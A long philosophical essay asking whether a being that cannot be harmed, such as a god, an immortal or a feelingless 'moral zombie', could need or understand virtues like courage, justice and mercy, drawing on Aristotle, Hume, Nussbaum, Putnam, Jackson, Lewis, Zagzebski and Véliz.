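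Nussbaum accepts that people can imagine a human life without property, so she leaves open whether the virtues of managing it belong on the list. She is more sceptical that communism would do away with justice and courage, and says Marx never described life under communism in enough detail for anyone to tell. Following Aristotle, she adds that solving one problem often creates another. If nobody owns anything, for example, nobody is free to do something fine with their own property. Epoché Magazine similarly argues that people under communism would still have to share out their time and attention, as a parent of four children does. This is a reasonable point, but it saves a broader virtue than the one Aristotle was discussing.

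Someone could raise the same objection about death. If medicine abolished ageing, disease and fatal accidents, courage might turn out to have been a kind of crutch too. Nussbaum's answer does not depend on whether medicine could do this. She thinks some limits, including mortality, are so central to human life that anyone without them would be a different kind of being. In this context, she remarks that an immortal would not be "part of the same search for good".

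Taken by itself, that remark is about whose good people are seeking. Aristotle had warned that an inquiry into the human good should not describe the good of a god, which no human being can attain. That does not settle whether a god could understand the inquiry.

The Marxian story suggests that people could understand a virtue they had outgrown. A historian living centuries after the end of private property might read about a poor man who gave away his only coat. She will never own a coat or give one away, but she should be able to explain why his neighbours admired him. She has an advantage over many invulnerable beings, though, because she knows what it is to be cold.

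Nussbaum also argues that the standards for judging between rival accounts of a virtue have to come from inside human life, which creates more difficulty for an outsider. These standards include people's wishes for a flourishing life as well as the evidence. An immortal judging between two full definitions of courage, or of patience, would have to use human wishes as its standard and set aside its own, and it might not notice when it had failed. If asked whether a woman should make peace with her eighty-six-year-old father this year or wait until they have both calmed down, a being with endless time could easily forget his age and recommend waiting.

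### Why gods would have no word for justice

Nussbaum draws on a passage in the *Politics* where Aristotle denies that animals or gods have a concept such as justice. He thinks that animals are unable to form the concept and that gods lack the experience of limits behind it. She notes that he does not explicitly say in this passage that the gods lack virtues, though he does in the *Nicomachean Ethics*.

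So the animals lack an ability that justice requires, whereas the gods lack any occasion for it. The gods' lack of occasion is a good reason to think they would never conceive of justice on their own, but a much weaker reason to think they couldn't learn it from someone else. Someone explaining justice to a god that had never gone short of anything couldn't ask it to remember how that felt, so she would have to begin with what shortage does to people.

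### Borrowing the word "courage"

Nussbaum allows that the experiences behind a word may belong to other members of the speaker's linguistic community, "broadly construed". A god who would never have invented the word "justice" might therefore learn it from people who needed it.

Putnam, who could not tell elms from beeches, gives another example in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*. Most people who wear gold rings could not tell gold from a good imitation, but they can still refer to gold because they rely on people who can tell the difference. Putnam calls this the division of linguistic labour. He compares words such as "gold" to a steamship, which needs a crew, and thinks philosophers have treated all words as if they were hammers, which one person can use.

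He also argued that what a word refers to does not depend only on what is in the speaker's head. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. When the inhabitants say "water", they are talking about that liquid, even if their thoughts and feelings exactly match those of people on Earth.

Immortals whom nothing could hurt, living on their own planet, might use the word "courage" for keeping calm at chess. By Nussbaum's method, they would not be talking about courage, because their word is for acting well in a different area of life. But an immortal who lived among human beings and learned the word from them could mean by "courage" what they mean, just as Putnam means elms by "elm" even though he can't tell elms from beeches.

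Nussbaum does not say who counts as a member of a linguistic community. But membership cannot require a speaker to have had the experience behind every word, or there would be no point in allowing the experience to be someone else's. Talking with people and accepting their corrections seems a more natural test, and an immortal could pass it. Putnam's examples are mostly trees, metals and animals. But *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* explains that Richard Boyd and other moral realists have used this kind of theory to explain what moral words refer to, so there is precedent for applying it to courage.

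Even to acquire a word, a speaker can't rely entirely on deference to others. Putnam imagines a man who points at a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger. The man's word "tiger" may still refer to tigers, but nobody would say he knows what it means. To acquire a word, a speaker needs some idea of what the thing is typically like, and communities expect more for some words than for others. English speakers, for example, have to be able to tell tigers from leopards but don't have to be able to tell elms from beeches.

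"Courage" is probably closer to "tiger" than to "elm", in that speakers have to know what a typical case is like. If someone called a toddler brave for crawling towards a cliff, and went on saying such things after being corrected, people would conclude that he didn't know the word. An invulnerable speaker would therefore have to learn the typical cases, in which someone knows about a danger, minds it, and faces it for a good reason. It could learn these from conversation and stories, as most children do, usually well before they have been in any danger.

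Beyond that, deference secures very little. Putnam can refer to elms but cannot pick one out on a walk or explain what makes it an elm. A being that understood courage in this way could not reliably recognise a brave act in an unusual case, and could not explain why it was brave. Borrowing the word also would not show the being what fear is like, move it to admire anyone, or make it brave. It might gain some of these other kinds of understanding, but it would have to get them in some other way, as Putnam could have learned about elms from a book.

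Courage also differs from elms in whom one can ask. Putnam can take a leaf to a botanist, but people who have been very frightened are not authorities on what courage requires, even though their fear helps give the word its subject. Soldiers who have been through the same battle disagree about who was brave in it. Because of such disagreements, an invulnerable being that relies on these people for what "courage" is about must still do some of the judging itself.

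In one respect, though, the being would be better off with "courage" than Putnam was with "elm". The thin definition of courage, acting well in the face of serious harm, includes the problem courage addresses, so anyone who has learned it knows roughly what courage is for. Putnam's idea of an elm, a tree that sheds its leaves, applied equally to a beech. But the thin definition is not enough to judge particular people, such as whether the builder who has had a stroke is being brave or only proud when he tries to cross the room without ringing for the nurse.

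## Would a being that cannot be harmed have any use for virtues?

The oldest argument that such a being would have no use for virtues comes from Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle finds it absurd to imagine the gods making contracts, returning deposits or facing dangers because it is noble to do so. To be generous, they would need someone to give to and money to give, and he thinks it strange for gods to have money. Praising them for temperance would be tasteless, because they have no bad appetites to control. He concludes that the gods must spend their time in contemplation, since they are alive and happy and no other activity is worthy of them. He uses this conclusion to argue that contemplation is the best activity for human beings too, and he expects his readers to accept the point about the gods readily.

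Aristotle says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that gods, like animals, have neither virtue nor vice, though a god's condition is higher than virtue. So a god who has never been brave is not a coward either. In the *Politics* he adds that anyone so self-sufficient that they don't need a community must be a beast or a god.

Homer's gods can be harmed, and courage would be useful to them. When a mortal's spear cuts Aphrodite's wrist in the *Iliad*, she drops the son she is rescuing and goes crying to her mother. Aristotle gives a different reason why the gods lack each virtue, and only his reason about courage concerns harm. His gods lack temperance because their appetites need no restraint, and generosity because they have nobody to give to. The reason about generosity works only for gods who keep to themselves, and a Greek farmer who sacrificed an ox in the hope of rain thought the gods could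 give to humans.

### Virtues as correctives

The British philosopher Philippa Foot generalized Aristotle's thought about temperance in her essay *Virtues and Vices* (1978), which proposes that virtues are correctives. Some correct a temptation. Industriousness is a virtue only because people are tempted to be idle, and nobody would need courage if fear only ever kept people away from things they ought to avoid. Others make up for a motive that is too weak. People look after their own rights without any special virtue, but they need justice because they care less about other people's rights.

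Foot used a similar idea in her early work on pride. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), she argued that nobody could intelligibly be proud of laying one hand over the other three times in an hour, unless something such as a stroke had made it difficult. The builder who lost the use of his right side might be proud of it. Staying calm on a battlefield would likewise be no achievement for a god, because a god cannot be harmed.

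This seems to imply that a woman who returns a lost wallet without a second thought is less honest than one who agonises over it. Foot avoids the implication by relating each virtue to what human beings in general find hard. Because people generally find danger hard to face, a man who feels no fear can still count as brave if he sees the danger and cares about what he might lose. This reasoning would not make a fearless god brave, because gods in general would not find danger hard to face.

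Philosophers disagree about whether acting well requires temptation. Many readers of Kant think he gives moral credit only to people who overcome their inclinations. *Temptation and Easy Virtue* argues that they misread him, and that he says only that a dutiful motive is easier to detect when it conflicts with inclination. If so, an untempted god could act well for the right reasons, but onlookers would have trouble telling that it did.

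An invulnerable being also has more use for virtues on Foot's account than on Aristotle's, because it can be tempted even if it cannot be harmed. Zeus's affairs with mortal women, for example, never ruin his health, but they usually end badly for the women. An indestructible being might even be more prone to some faults than people are. With endless time, it could put everything off, and if nothing ever hurt it, it could easily become careless about what hurts others. It would then need correctives for these faults, some of which might have no human name.

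### Justice without shortage

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume argues that justice is useful only in certain circumstances. By justice he mainly means respect for property and promises. He first imagines a world so abundant that everyone has more than they could want without working for it. People there would be as kind and friendly as anyone could wish, but nobody would call anything "mine", just as nobody now claims to own the air, because anyone who lost something could take another just as good.

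He then leaves goods as scarce as they are now and imagines that people care about others as much as about themselves. Such neighbours would not need boundary stones between their fields. Finally, he supposes that goods are so scarce that no rule could save most people. After a shipwreck, he thinks, survivors may grab whatever will keep them afloat without asking who owns it. Justice is useful between these extremes, where goods are limited but work can produce more, and where people favour themselves and their friends but can learn to be fair.

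Death makes no difference in any of these cases. The people in Hume's land of plenty would have no use for property even if they all died at seventy. Hume brings in dependence only when he imagines a creature that can survive and reproduce without help and never deals with others of its kind. He thinks it would be as incapable of justice as of conversation.

Another of Hume's cases is more alarming for anyone who hopes a powerful being would be just. Hume imagines rational creatures who live among human beings but are too weak to ever make people feel their resentment. He thinks people would owe these creatures gentle treatment but not, strictly speaking, justice. By the same reasoning, an invulnerable being living among people would have reason to be kind to them but no reason to respect their rights.

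This is hard to accept, and Hume himself gives some evidence against it. He remarks that Europeans imagined they were in this position towards the Indians, and so threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. If weak creatures have fields and can go hungry, rules about who may harvest which field are useful to them, even if those rules matter little to someone strong enough to trample the corn.

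### Whose weakness does a virtue need?

Hume's example of weak creatures shows that a virtue may be useless to the being that has it but useful to everyone around it. It helps to ask separately what a being must be vulnerable to in order to exercise a virtue, and what the people around it must be vulnerable to.

| Virtue | What the being itself needs | What other people need |
|---|---|---|
| Courage | Suffering, death or some other serious loss to risk | Nothing in particular |
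| Temperance | Unruly appetites, but none of the four vulnerabilities | To be open to harm from those appetites, if the being cannot harm itself |
| Justice | None of the four, if it is judging or sharing out goods for others | To be short of something, or open to wrongs |
| Generosity | Something to give, but none of the four | To be better off for the gift |
| Gratitude | To benefit from others, usually by depending on them | The ability to help |
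| Patience | Delay or annoyance that it minds | To be slow, or hard to help |
| Honesty | None of the four | To rely on what it tells them |

Courage does not depend on any one of suffering, aging, dying or needing help. A man who feels no pain can risk his life, and an immortal can risk being burned. A being that can neither suffer nor die might still have something to lose, such as a friend's good opinion. But if it would not mind losing anything, it has no occasion to be brave.

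Gratitude comes closest to requiring dependence, but it requires only a benefit. A rich man can be grateful for a birthday cake he did not need. A god that was fond of the builder could be grateful to the builder's nurse for being kind to him, as parents are grateful to a good teacher. But the god would then be a little vulnerable through him, because it would mind if the nurse were cruel.

Ageing and death matter most to patience, because a mortal who waits uses up limited time. An immortal loses nothing by waiting a year, and if it also feels no irritation, its patience is unimpressive. The people it waits for may not care. A man who takes twenty minutes to button his shirt needs somebody who won't hurry him, and an immortal can do that as well as a saint can. Its honesty would be even more useful. People tell many lies because they fear punishment or embarrassment, and an invulnerable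 being would fear neither. It could still lie to get its own way, though, and people who couldn't check its word would have no protection.

An invulnerable being that lived among human beings would regularly have use for most of the virtues on this list, but it would have little use for any of them if it lived alone.

### Odysseus turns down immortality

In the *Odyssey*, the nymph Calypso keeps Odysseus on her island for seven years and offers to make him immortal and ageless if he will stay. He admits that she is more beautiful than his wife Penelope, who will grow old and die, but he still wants to go home. In her essay *Transcending Humanity* (1990), Nussbaum asks why readers also want him to leave. She suggests that what they admire in him, and the kind of love they hope he will return to, belong to a life with limits. On the island he would have no dangers to outwit. Even sport would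 lose its point, because athletic excellence depends on a body that gets tired.

A discussion in *Political Theory on Death and Dying* suggests that love of his own drives Odysseus's choice, and that mortality comes with it. Odysseus himself was probably not choosing mortality. If Calypso had offered to make Penelope immortal too and send him home to her, he might have been delighted.

Nussbaum made the case more systematically in *Mortal Immortals*, a chapter of *The Therapy of Desire* (1994). She described courage as a way of acting in the face of death, and moderation as the management of appetites that can make people ill and eventually kill them. Justice and generosity, she argued, deal with things people need to live, such as food. If children could survive without parents, and citizens without a city, relationships would become optional and playful, like those of Homer's gods. People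 also pursue many activities with such dedication because they know they can choose them only a limited number of times. She concluded that removing all finitude, and mortality in particular, would bring about "the death of value as we know it".

Fischer (1999), in *Contribution on Martha Nussbaum's The Therapy of Desire*, replies that immortals would still need courage to face horrible pain, disfigurement, separation from the people they love, and financial ruin. Their children would still need protection from injury and its psychological effects. Just distribution would still matter, because people who cannot starve to death can still live wretchedly. An unhappy marriage might matter even more, since the misery could last for ever. Fischer also suggests that an immortal philosopher could still take pride in publishing in a leading journal, because endless time to succeed would also allow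 endless rejections. He imagines the humiliation of an immortal who is asked why she has managed only one paper.

Fischer is right about courage, and Nussbaum's other work supports him. First Things' *Moral Luck and the Fragility of the Good Life* quotes her book *The Fragility of Goodness* (1986) as saying that courage requires the risk of death "or of serious damage". Her thin definition of courage, taken from Aristotle, also covers serious harms other than death, so an immortal who can lose an arm still has a use for courage.

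Fischer's replies apply less well to a being that nothing can harm. Each one identifies a harm that immortals could still suffer, so none challenges the idea that virtue requires something to be at stake. Nussbaum wrote about removing all finitude as well as about removing death, and Fischer's examples answer only her argument about death.

In a later overview of his work on death, Fischer separates two kinds of immortality. Someone who is medically immortal will never die of disease or old age but can still die by falling off a cliff, and by one estimate would live about six thousand years on average. Someone who is truly immortal cannot die at all and knows it. Fischer thinks that many arguments against immortality work, if at all, only against true immortality. A medically immortal woman might need more courage than an ordinary firefighter to run into a burning house, because she risks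 losing thousands of years of life rather than decades.

Nussbaum has since changed her mind about some of this. In her essay *The Damage of Death* (2013), she criticises "a younger Martha", according to Soifer's (2017) review of *The Metaphysics and Ethics of Death*, the volume in which the essay appeared. She now criticises the ancient philosopher Epicurus, who held that death is nothing to us, on slightly different grounds, and partly credits Fischer for the change. Another review of the volume reports that she now thinks most deaths are bad for people because they interrupt cherished projects. In the abstract of a lecture for the University of Chicago series *Chicago's Best Ideas*, Nussbaum says her 1994 attempt to reconcile people to short lives was flawed.

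She still worries about living for ever, but mostly for other reasons. Soifer mentions her concern that a world in which everyone lived for ever might be insupportable, and that it might damage relations between the generations, including having and raising children. These are reasons for a society to be wary of immortality, but they do not show that an immortal would lack courage or love. Her change of mind therefore weakens the case that the virtues need death in particular, but not the more modest claim in *The Fragility of Goodness* that courage needs a risk of something serious.

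### Could anything matter to an indestructible robot?

The novelist and philosopher Ayn Rand made a much stronger claim, that an invulnerable being could have no values. In *The Objectivist Ethics* (1961), she asks readers to imagine an immortal robot that moves and acts but that nothing can affect, change, damage or destroy. She says it could have no values because nothing could be for it or against it. She defines a value as something one acts to gain or keep, which presupposes an alternative. She thinks the basic alternative is between existing and not existing, which only living things face. She goes on to argue that a living thing's own life is its ultimate value.

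Nothing can change Rand's robot, so it cannot even learn that it is raining, because learning is a change. An argument about a being that can know things but cannot be harmed needs a less extreme example, a robot that can take in information but cannot come to harm. It is much less obvious that such a robot could value nothing. It might want a forest to survive, and the forest might burn. Rand would have to say that a being can value only what affects its own survival or welfare, but people make plans that will help their grandchildren only after they themselves are dead.

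The American philosopher Robert Nozick examines Ayn Rand's reasoning in *On the Randian Argument* (1971). He accepts that being alive may be necessary for having any values, but denies that this makes life itself a value. Having cancer is necessary for being cured of it, but that doesn't make cancer good. He also points out that Rand has not shown why someone could not rationally prefer to die for something he values. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade seems to do this. If something can matter more to him than his own existence, its importance need not come from the threat to his existence, and things might also matter to a being that faces no such threat.

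In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas gives a more careful account of where value comes from, starting with metabolism. A stone goes on existing without doing anything, but an organism dies unless it keeps taking in new matter and getting rid of old. Jonas infers that even a simple organism has a stake in staying alive, and that some things around it are therefore good or bad for it. He contrasts an animal with a torpedo that steers itself towards a ship. He denies that the torpedo has any purpose of its own, since it exists just as well when it is switched off.

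Jonas's account of how anything first came to matter to anyone is plausible, but it does not show that things can matter only to beings that began in this way. Writing probably began as a way to keep track of grain and livestock, and people now also use it for love letters. Jonas would need a further argument that concern cannot outlive the needs that produced it, or arise without them. Without one, an indestructible being that cares about a forest remains a coherent idea, though Jonas gives some reason to wonder how it would have come to care.

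### From "no need" to "no understanding"

Suppose that Aristotle is right after all, and an invulnerable being has no use for courage. Someone might then argue as follows:

1. A virtue answers some problem, as courage answers danger.
2. An invulnerable being does not have that problem.
3. So the virtue is of no use to it.
4. So it cannot understand the virtue.

Having no use for virtues would not by itself prevent a being from understanding them. A teetotaller can know what a hangover cure is for, and a doctor who eats bread every day may even understand better than her patient with coeliac disease why he must not eat it.

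Aristotle's own argument shows that understanding a virtue depends little on needing it. He was not a god, but he worked out that courage would be pointless for gods by combining what he knew about courage with what he believed about gods. A god that knew as much about courage and about human beings could work out that courage is useful to humans. Aristotle's god may know nothing about courage, since he says in the *Metaphysics* that divine thought has itself as its object. But that god would be ignorant because it never thinks about people, not because it is safe from harm.

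Hume says that in a world of plenty nobody would ever have "dreamed of" justice, and in a passage of his *Treatise* reprinted in *Justice and Property*, he says that perfect abundance would destroy "the very idea of justice". These claims, like Aristotle's remark that gods have no concept of justice, are about where the idea comes from. They leave open whether people with no use for justice could learn the idea from a visitor who already had it.

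Hume describes a creature that can reason but doesn't know human nature, and that tries to design rules of property for mankind. Its first idea is to give the most property to the most virtuous people. Hume thinks this would destroy society, because merit is hard to judge and everyone overrates his own. The creature makes this mistake because it doesn't know these two facts, but it could learn both from a history of the English Civil War, in which some religious enthusiasts believed that only saints should inherit the earth. Hume says that common sense and slight experience are enough to find the right rules.

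The argument would be valid with the added premise that nobody can understand what a virtue is for without having had the problem it helps with. But that premise is far too strong, because it would mean that a childless man could not understand why parents of newborn twins need patience.

A weaker premise is more believable. Perhaps a being must have had some problem of its own before it can understand what it is for anything to be a problem. The doctor has at least had stomach aches, and the teetotaller has had headaches. Homer's gods and Fischer's immortals would easily meet this requirement too. It would exclude only a being for which nothing could ever go badly, and even that being might meet it if it could care about a forest and see it burn.

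Nussbaum hints at a third premise in *Transcending Humanity*. She says Christianity seems to grant that a truly just god must have lived a human life and understood it in the only way possible, by suffering and dying. She is commenting on what Christians believe and doesn't argue for the premise at length. The premise would close the gap only if suffering taught something about the virtues that a being could not learn by watching and listening to people.

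## Can one understand suffering and fear without having felt them?

Most people think that suffering does teach something nobody can learn by watching. A man with a kidney stone is likely to tell his wife that she has no idea what it is like, and she is unlikely to argue. Applied to the virtues, this thought becomes the argument from experience:

1. To understand courage, a being must fully grasp the concept of fear, and to understand mercy, it must fully grasp the concept of suffering.
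2. Nobody can fully grasp the concept of fear or of suffering without having felt it.
3. An invulnerable being has never felt either.
4. So an invulnerable being cannot understand courage or mercy.

The third premise is true only of beings that are free of suffering. Homer's Aphrodite, who ran crying to her mother with a cut wrist, has felt both suffering and fear. Even a being that nothing can injure may have felt fear if it did not know it was invulnerable. A god's son who grew up among shepherds and thought he was one of them might be terrified the first time he slipped on a cliff.

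The word "fully" makes the second premise plausible, because somebody who has never been afraid does seem to miss something about fear. But it also makes the first premise doubtful. Most people who have never felt what a soldier feels under shellfire can still explain why it was brave of him to go back for a friend. If a partial grasp of fear is enough to understand courage, the conclusion does not follow.

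### A God who has never been afraid

In a 1978 paper, *On the Compossibility of the Divine Attributes*, the philosopher David Blumenfeld put the second premise to a different use, arguing that no being could be both all-powerful and all-knowing. According to Luhmann, in *The Concept of God*, Blumenfeld took perfect knowledge to include fully understanding every meaningful proposition. To be afraid is to believe oneself in danger, and nothing could endanger an omnipotent being. Frustration requires an obstacle, and nothing could obstruct such a being's will. Blumenfeld thought such a being could not despair either. An omnipotent God would therefore never fully know what people mean when they say they are frightened or in despair, and so would not be omniscient.

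Nagasawa (2003), in *Divine Omniscience and Experience*, points out that this argument works only if the second premise is a necessary truth. If it merely happened to be true, an omnipotent God could make it false. The argument about the virtues needs only the weaker premise that fearless beings never in fact come to grasp fear, as long as the invulnerable being in question cannot change the laws of psychology.

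Blumenfeld considered two objections to his argument. A Platonist, who thinks that all knowledge is a purely intellectual grasp of abstract ideas, would say that God can grasp the idea of fear without the feeling. Blumenfeld conceded that this view would defeat his argument if true, but he thought it was false. A Christian might say that God learned about fear by becoming human. Blumenfeld replied that the Incarnation would then not have been an act of grace, since God would have needed it to complete his own knowledge. Luhmann answers that Christians can believe Christ came to know human weakness without believing that God was incomplete before. But this leaves it unclear how God understood fear before the Incarnation.

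Luhmann also notes that the Incarnation would not help God understand remorse, because Christians believe that Christ never did anything wrong. He suggests that God might understand remorse imaginatively, through empathy. If God can understand remorse this way, it is hard to see why God would need to become human to understand fear.

Grim (2006), in *Impossibility Arguments*, adds lust and envy, which a morally perfect God could not feel, and the sense of one's own ignorance, which no omniscient being could have, even a weak one. He distinguishes knowing that something is so, knowing how to do something, and knowing a feeling by acquaintance. Believers can escape his examples by defining omniscience as knowledge of every true proposition, though Grim thinks this weakens the idea of omniscience. A defender of invulnerable beings can make the same move more easily, because such a being needs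 to know only enough to understand courage and mercy. Acquaintance with fear may not be part of that.

### Three ways to learn about fear

In 2002 the philosopher Torin Alter proposed three ways a God who had never been afraid could still fully grasp fear. In a paper replying to Alter, Nagasawa argues that traditional believers cannot accept any of them.

Alter first suggests that God perceives what is in people's minds. If a woman dwells on her fear during silent prayer, God perceives the fear and so learns what fear is. Nagasawa objects that, according to many theologians, human feelings cannot reach God at all. They also think that God depends on nothing outside himself, so part of his knowledge could not depend on frightened people. And if nobody had ever felt fear, God would not have known what it is, so he would be omniscient only by luck.

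The second suggestion is that God is acquainted with the components of fear and works out what they would be like together. Nagasawa doubts that anyone can say what the components are. He adds that, on the traditional view, God does not work things out. Thomas Aquinas taught that God sees everything at once, without reasoning from one thing to the next.

For the third, Alter imagines a man who has never seen red. While the man sleeps, a surgeon puts his brain into the state it would be in if he had seen red. He wakes up with a false memory of red and so knows what it looks like. Alter thinks God could give himself a false memory of fear in the same way. Nagasawa replies that God has no brain to alter, and that a false memory seems to involve a false belief about the past, which God cannot have. Alter had anticipated the second point and said that God would know the memory was false. Nagasawa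 answers that someone might know a belief is false and still hold it. This answer seems weak, because a false memory may not involve a false belief at all, just as a man who has lost a leg can feel an itch in the missing foot without believing the foot is there.

Nagasawa may well be right that traditional theists cannot use Alter's suggestions. But his objections depend mostly on doctrines about God, and an invulnerable being other than God could have a brain, reason step by step and learn from frightened people. Alter's second suggestion looks the most useful for such a being, because it doesn't require telepathy or surgery. A being that had never feared for itself might still have been startled, wanted something badly, and waited without knowing whether it would get it. It could perhaps combine these experiences into a fair idea of fear, though a being that had never felt anything would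 have no such experiences to combine.

### Mary shuts her fingers in a drawer

*Epiphenomenal Qualia* (Jackson, 1982) gives the best-known example of someone who knows the facts about an experience without having had it. Mary is a brilliant scientist who lives in a black-and-white room and studies the world on a black-and-white television. She knows every physical fact about what happens when people look at a ripe tomato, from the wavelengths of the light to the movements of the throat when they say "red". Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something when she left the room and saw a tomato. He concluded that there are more facts than the physical ones. He thought a similar argument could be made about bodily sensations, and mentioned the "hurtfulness" of pain as something no amount of physical information includes.

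Suppose Mary has never been in pain either. She knows which nerves fire when a drawer closes on someone's fingers, and she has read thousands of accounts by people it has happened to. On her first day outside, she shuts a drawer on her own fingers. She will probably think she has learned what the pain is like, but she is much less likely to think she has learned why people shouldn't inflict it on each other.

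The American philosopher David Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, agreed that experience gives people something, but denied that it is information. His example is Vegemite, a salty yeast spread. Someone who has tasted it can recognise and imagine the taste, and can predict whether she would want a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. These are abilities, and Lewis was not surprised that lessons fail to produce them. In *What Experience Teaches*, Lewis (1988) adds the ability to remember the experience.

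Lewis compared people to a machine with two functions. It stores and reasons about the information it is given, and it makes a template of any pattern it meets and uses the template to recognise that pattern later. If the machine has a complete description of a pattern but has never met it, it has no template. Lewis thought that such a machine lacks an ability but is not missing any information, or at most has the information in a form it cannot use.

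Before the drawer, then, Mary could not have imagined pain or recognised it in herself. She could have recognised it in other people, because that depends on noticing faces and voices, but she would have lacked a quick way to predict it. A nurse who is about to move the builder's bad shoulder can imagine how it would feel and put a hand under his elbow first. A being without the template would have to work this out from anatomy and from what other patients had said, and it might hurt him before it had finished. If Lewis is right, this is a practical handicap that practice could reduce.

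Jackson later changed his mind about Mary. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he holds that someone with enough physical information could in principle deduce what seeing red is like. He thinks Mary seems to learn a new kind of fact because the senses deliver complicated information unusually quickly. He also says it was always a mistake to claim that nobody can know what pain is like without having felt it, since a false memory of pain would be enough. Lewis mentions the same exception when he states his opponents' case.

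So the second premise is false as stated, but a small change would preserve most of it. Perhaps a being can understand pain only if it has felt pain or carries the kind of trace that pain leaves. Almost no invulnerable being will have acquired such a trace by accident, and a memory of terror good enough to teach a being what terror is like might itself be unpleasant.

### A God who feels everyone's pain

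Linda Zagzebski, in *Omnisubjectivity*, argues that nobody can know what a conscious state is like without taking it on, at least in imagination. She infers that an all-knowing God must take on every conscious state, and so would know what it is like to be each person, bat and fish from that creature's own point of view. She calls this property omnisubjectivity.

Zagzebski models God's understanding of others' experiences on human empathy. She borrows an example from Julinna Oxley, whose friend has lost a mother she never got on with. Oxley has a good relationship with her own mother, so imagining her own mother's death would not help her understand her friend's grief. She has to imagine being her friend, whose grief may be mixed with anger and guilt, while knowing that the grief she feels is a copy of her friend's. God's empathy would cover beliefs and sensations as well as emotions, and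 each copy would match the original in both strength and quality.

Such a God could not drown, grow old or need rescuing, but he would still suffer. Zagzebski says that a copy of an emotion is itself an emotion, whereas a copy of a judgement is not a judgement. A God who empathised with a woman on a sinking ferry would feel terror as strong as hers without falsely judging that he was about to drown. If he empathises with everyone, he has felt more terror than any of his creatures.

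Zagzebski's proposal gives no example of a being that knows what suffering is like without suffering. Somebody might object that God's terror is not really suffering because he knows that it is a copy, just as people scream at horror films but willingly go back for more. But if God's copy is as easy to bear as the fear felt at a horror film, it leaves out the worst of what the woman on the ferry feels, and he does not know what it is like to be her. He suffers if the copy includes this. The proposal does suggest that a being could know what suffering is like without being in any danger, and so without being able to die or needing anyone's help.

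In a later book, also called *Omnisubjectivity*, Zagzebski offers two further models and answers the objection that nothing can affect God. One model compares God's grasp of a creature's experience to perception, and the other, panentheism, holds that the world exists within God. The perception model may not make God's grasp painless, because Zagzebski also says that God is present in a person's pain and grasps it as the person does. A doctor can look at a bruise without getting one, but does not grasp the bruise in that way.

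Zagzebski thinks that a God like this would have a much deeper grasp of what is good for people. That is plausible if he can also step back from what they feel. She observes that someone who copies another person's strong emotion at full strength may have no more insight than that person. The woman on the ferry may be too frightened to notice the life jackets, and a friend who shared her terror completely would not notice them either.

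### Véliz on moral zombies

Carissa Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that a being without feelings could not be a moral agent. Philosophers use "zombie" for an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves like one but experiences nothing. Véliz's moral zombie can give to charity, stand up for vulnerable people or betray them, but it never feels pain, guilt or sympathy. She thinks present-day algorithms resemble it because they make decisions that help and harm people but feel nothing.

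Véliz's reason is that nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without knowing from experience what pain is like. Suppose a zombie is standing on a woman's foot, and she asks it to stop because it hurts. The zombie steps off. Véliz doubts that it has responded to the reason the woman gave, since it has never felt pain. When people consider doing something harmful, she says, they imagine the pain it would cause and may flinch at the thought, and this guides what they do. A zombie lacks this guidance because it cannot feel anything.

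Véliz thinks that a sense of what pleasure and pain are like is enough for moral agency, and that a moral agent need not have felt every kind of pain. For example, a man can sympathise with a woman in labour and want to relieve her pain. Véliz accepts, though, that people often take special comfort from someone who has been through something similar.

She doesn't say how full this sense has to be. If a stubbed toe is enough, any being that has ever been hurt qualifies, including Homer's gods, but it is hard to see how a stubbed toe could show someone what it is like to lose a child. If the experience has to be much closer to the other person's, most cancer doctors and every male midwife will fail to qualify.

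Jackson mentions Hume's example of someone who has seen several shades of blue and can work out what another would look like. In the same way, a man who has had a toothache can probably imagine a worse one. Imagining grief from a toothache is more like working out the smell of coffee from the color blue. People do come to understand griefs they have never had, but mostly because bereaved people describe them. The less a listener's experience resembles the speaker's, the more his understanding depends on what she tells him. People born unable to feel pain are a practical test of this, since most of them have been frightened or sad.

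### Knowing what pain is like and knowing why it matters

Véliz's argument combines two claims. The first is that a being must have felt suffering to know what it is like, which is probably true except in the case of false memories. The second is that a being must know what suffering is like to see why relieving it matters. The example of Mary's drawer is a reason to doubt the second claim, since Mary seems to have known why people shouldn't crush each other's fingers before she crushed her own.

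The zombie on the woman's foot could know that she can't attend to anything else while it stands there, that she will limp tomorrow, and above all that she wants it to get off. If it moves because she wants it to, it has responded to a reason, and probably to the one she would give if asked. Véliz would say that this reason could not motivate the zombie, because she agrees with Hume that beliefs alone never motivate anyone to act. Even if she is right, the zombie could still know what the reason was.

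Véliz's own example of a moral mistake fits this reply. If a programmer told a machine never to make people cry, it would refuse to vaccinate children. She thinks this shows that instructions are only a stand-in for moral reasons. But the machine goes wrong because it was given a rule about crying without the reason crying usually matters. If someone explained that tears are often a sign of harm, and that a vaccine prevents a much greater harm, a being that could follow the explanation would understand the exception without having had an injection.

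Feeling pain is not enough to teach people that other people's pain matters. Véliz accepts this, and discusses psychopaths, who can feel pain but show little concern for anyone else's. She suggests that they may feel pain less than other people do, and cites evidence that people who tolerate pain better tend to be more callous. That is only a correlation, though, and a callous person who tolerates pain well still knows what pain is but lacks concern for others. If concern has to be added to experience, it may also be possible to add it to knowledge of pain that a being gained in some other way.

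People who have felt pain can also be ignorant of plain facts about it. Until the 1980s, some surgeons operated on newborns with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they believed that newborns could not feel pain or would not remember it. Measurements of babies' stress hormones helped to change the practice, and an invulnerable being could have understood those results as well as any surgeon.

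In *The human biological advantage over AI*, Stewart (2024) goes further than Véliz and claims that ethical understanding requires a biological nervous system. He says that people know murder is wrong because of how they feel when they think about what the victim went through. But a man whose wife poisons him in his sleep may feel nothing, and she has still murdered him. One would explain why this was wrong by talking about the years he lost and the trust he had in her, which doesn't require knowing what it is like to be poisoned.

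Much the same is true of fear. A being that has never been afraid can learn that fear makes people want to run, and that those who do run are often ashamed later. It can then explain why it was hard for a father to go back into a burning house for his daughter, and why people admire him. It cannot imagine itself at the door and predict whether it would go in, though many people who have been afraid can't predict that either.

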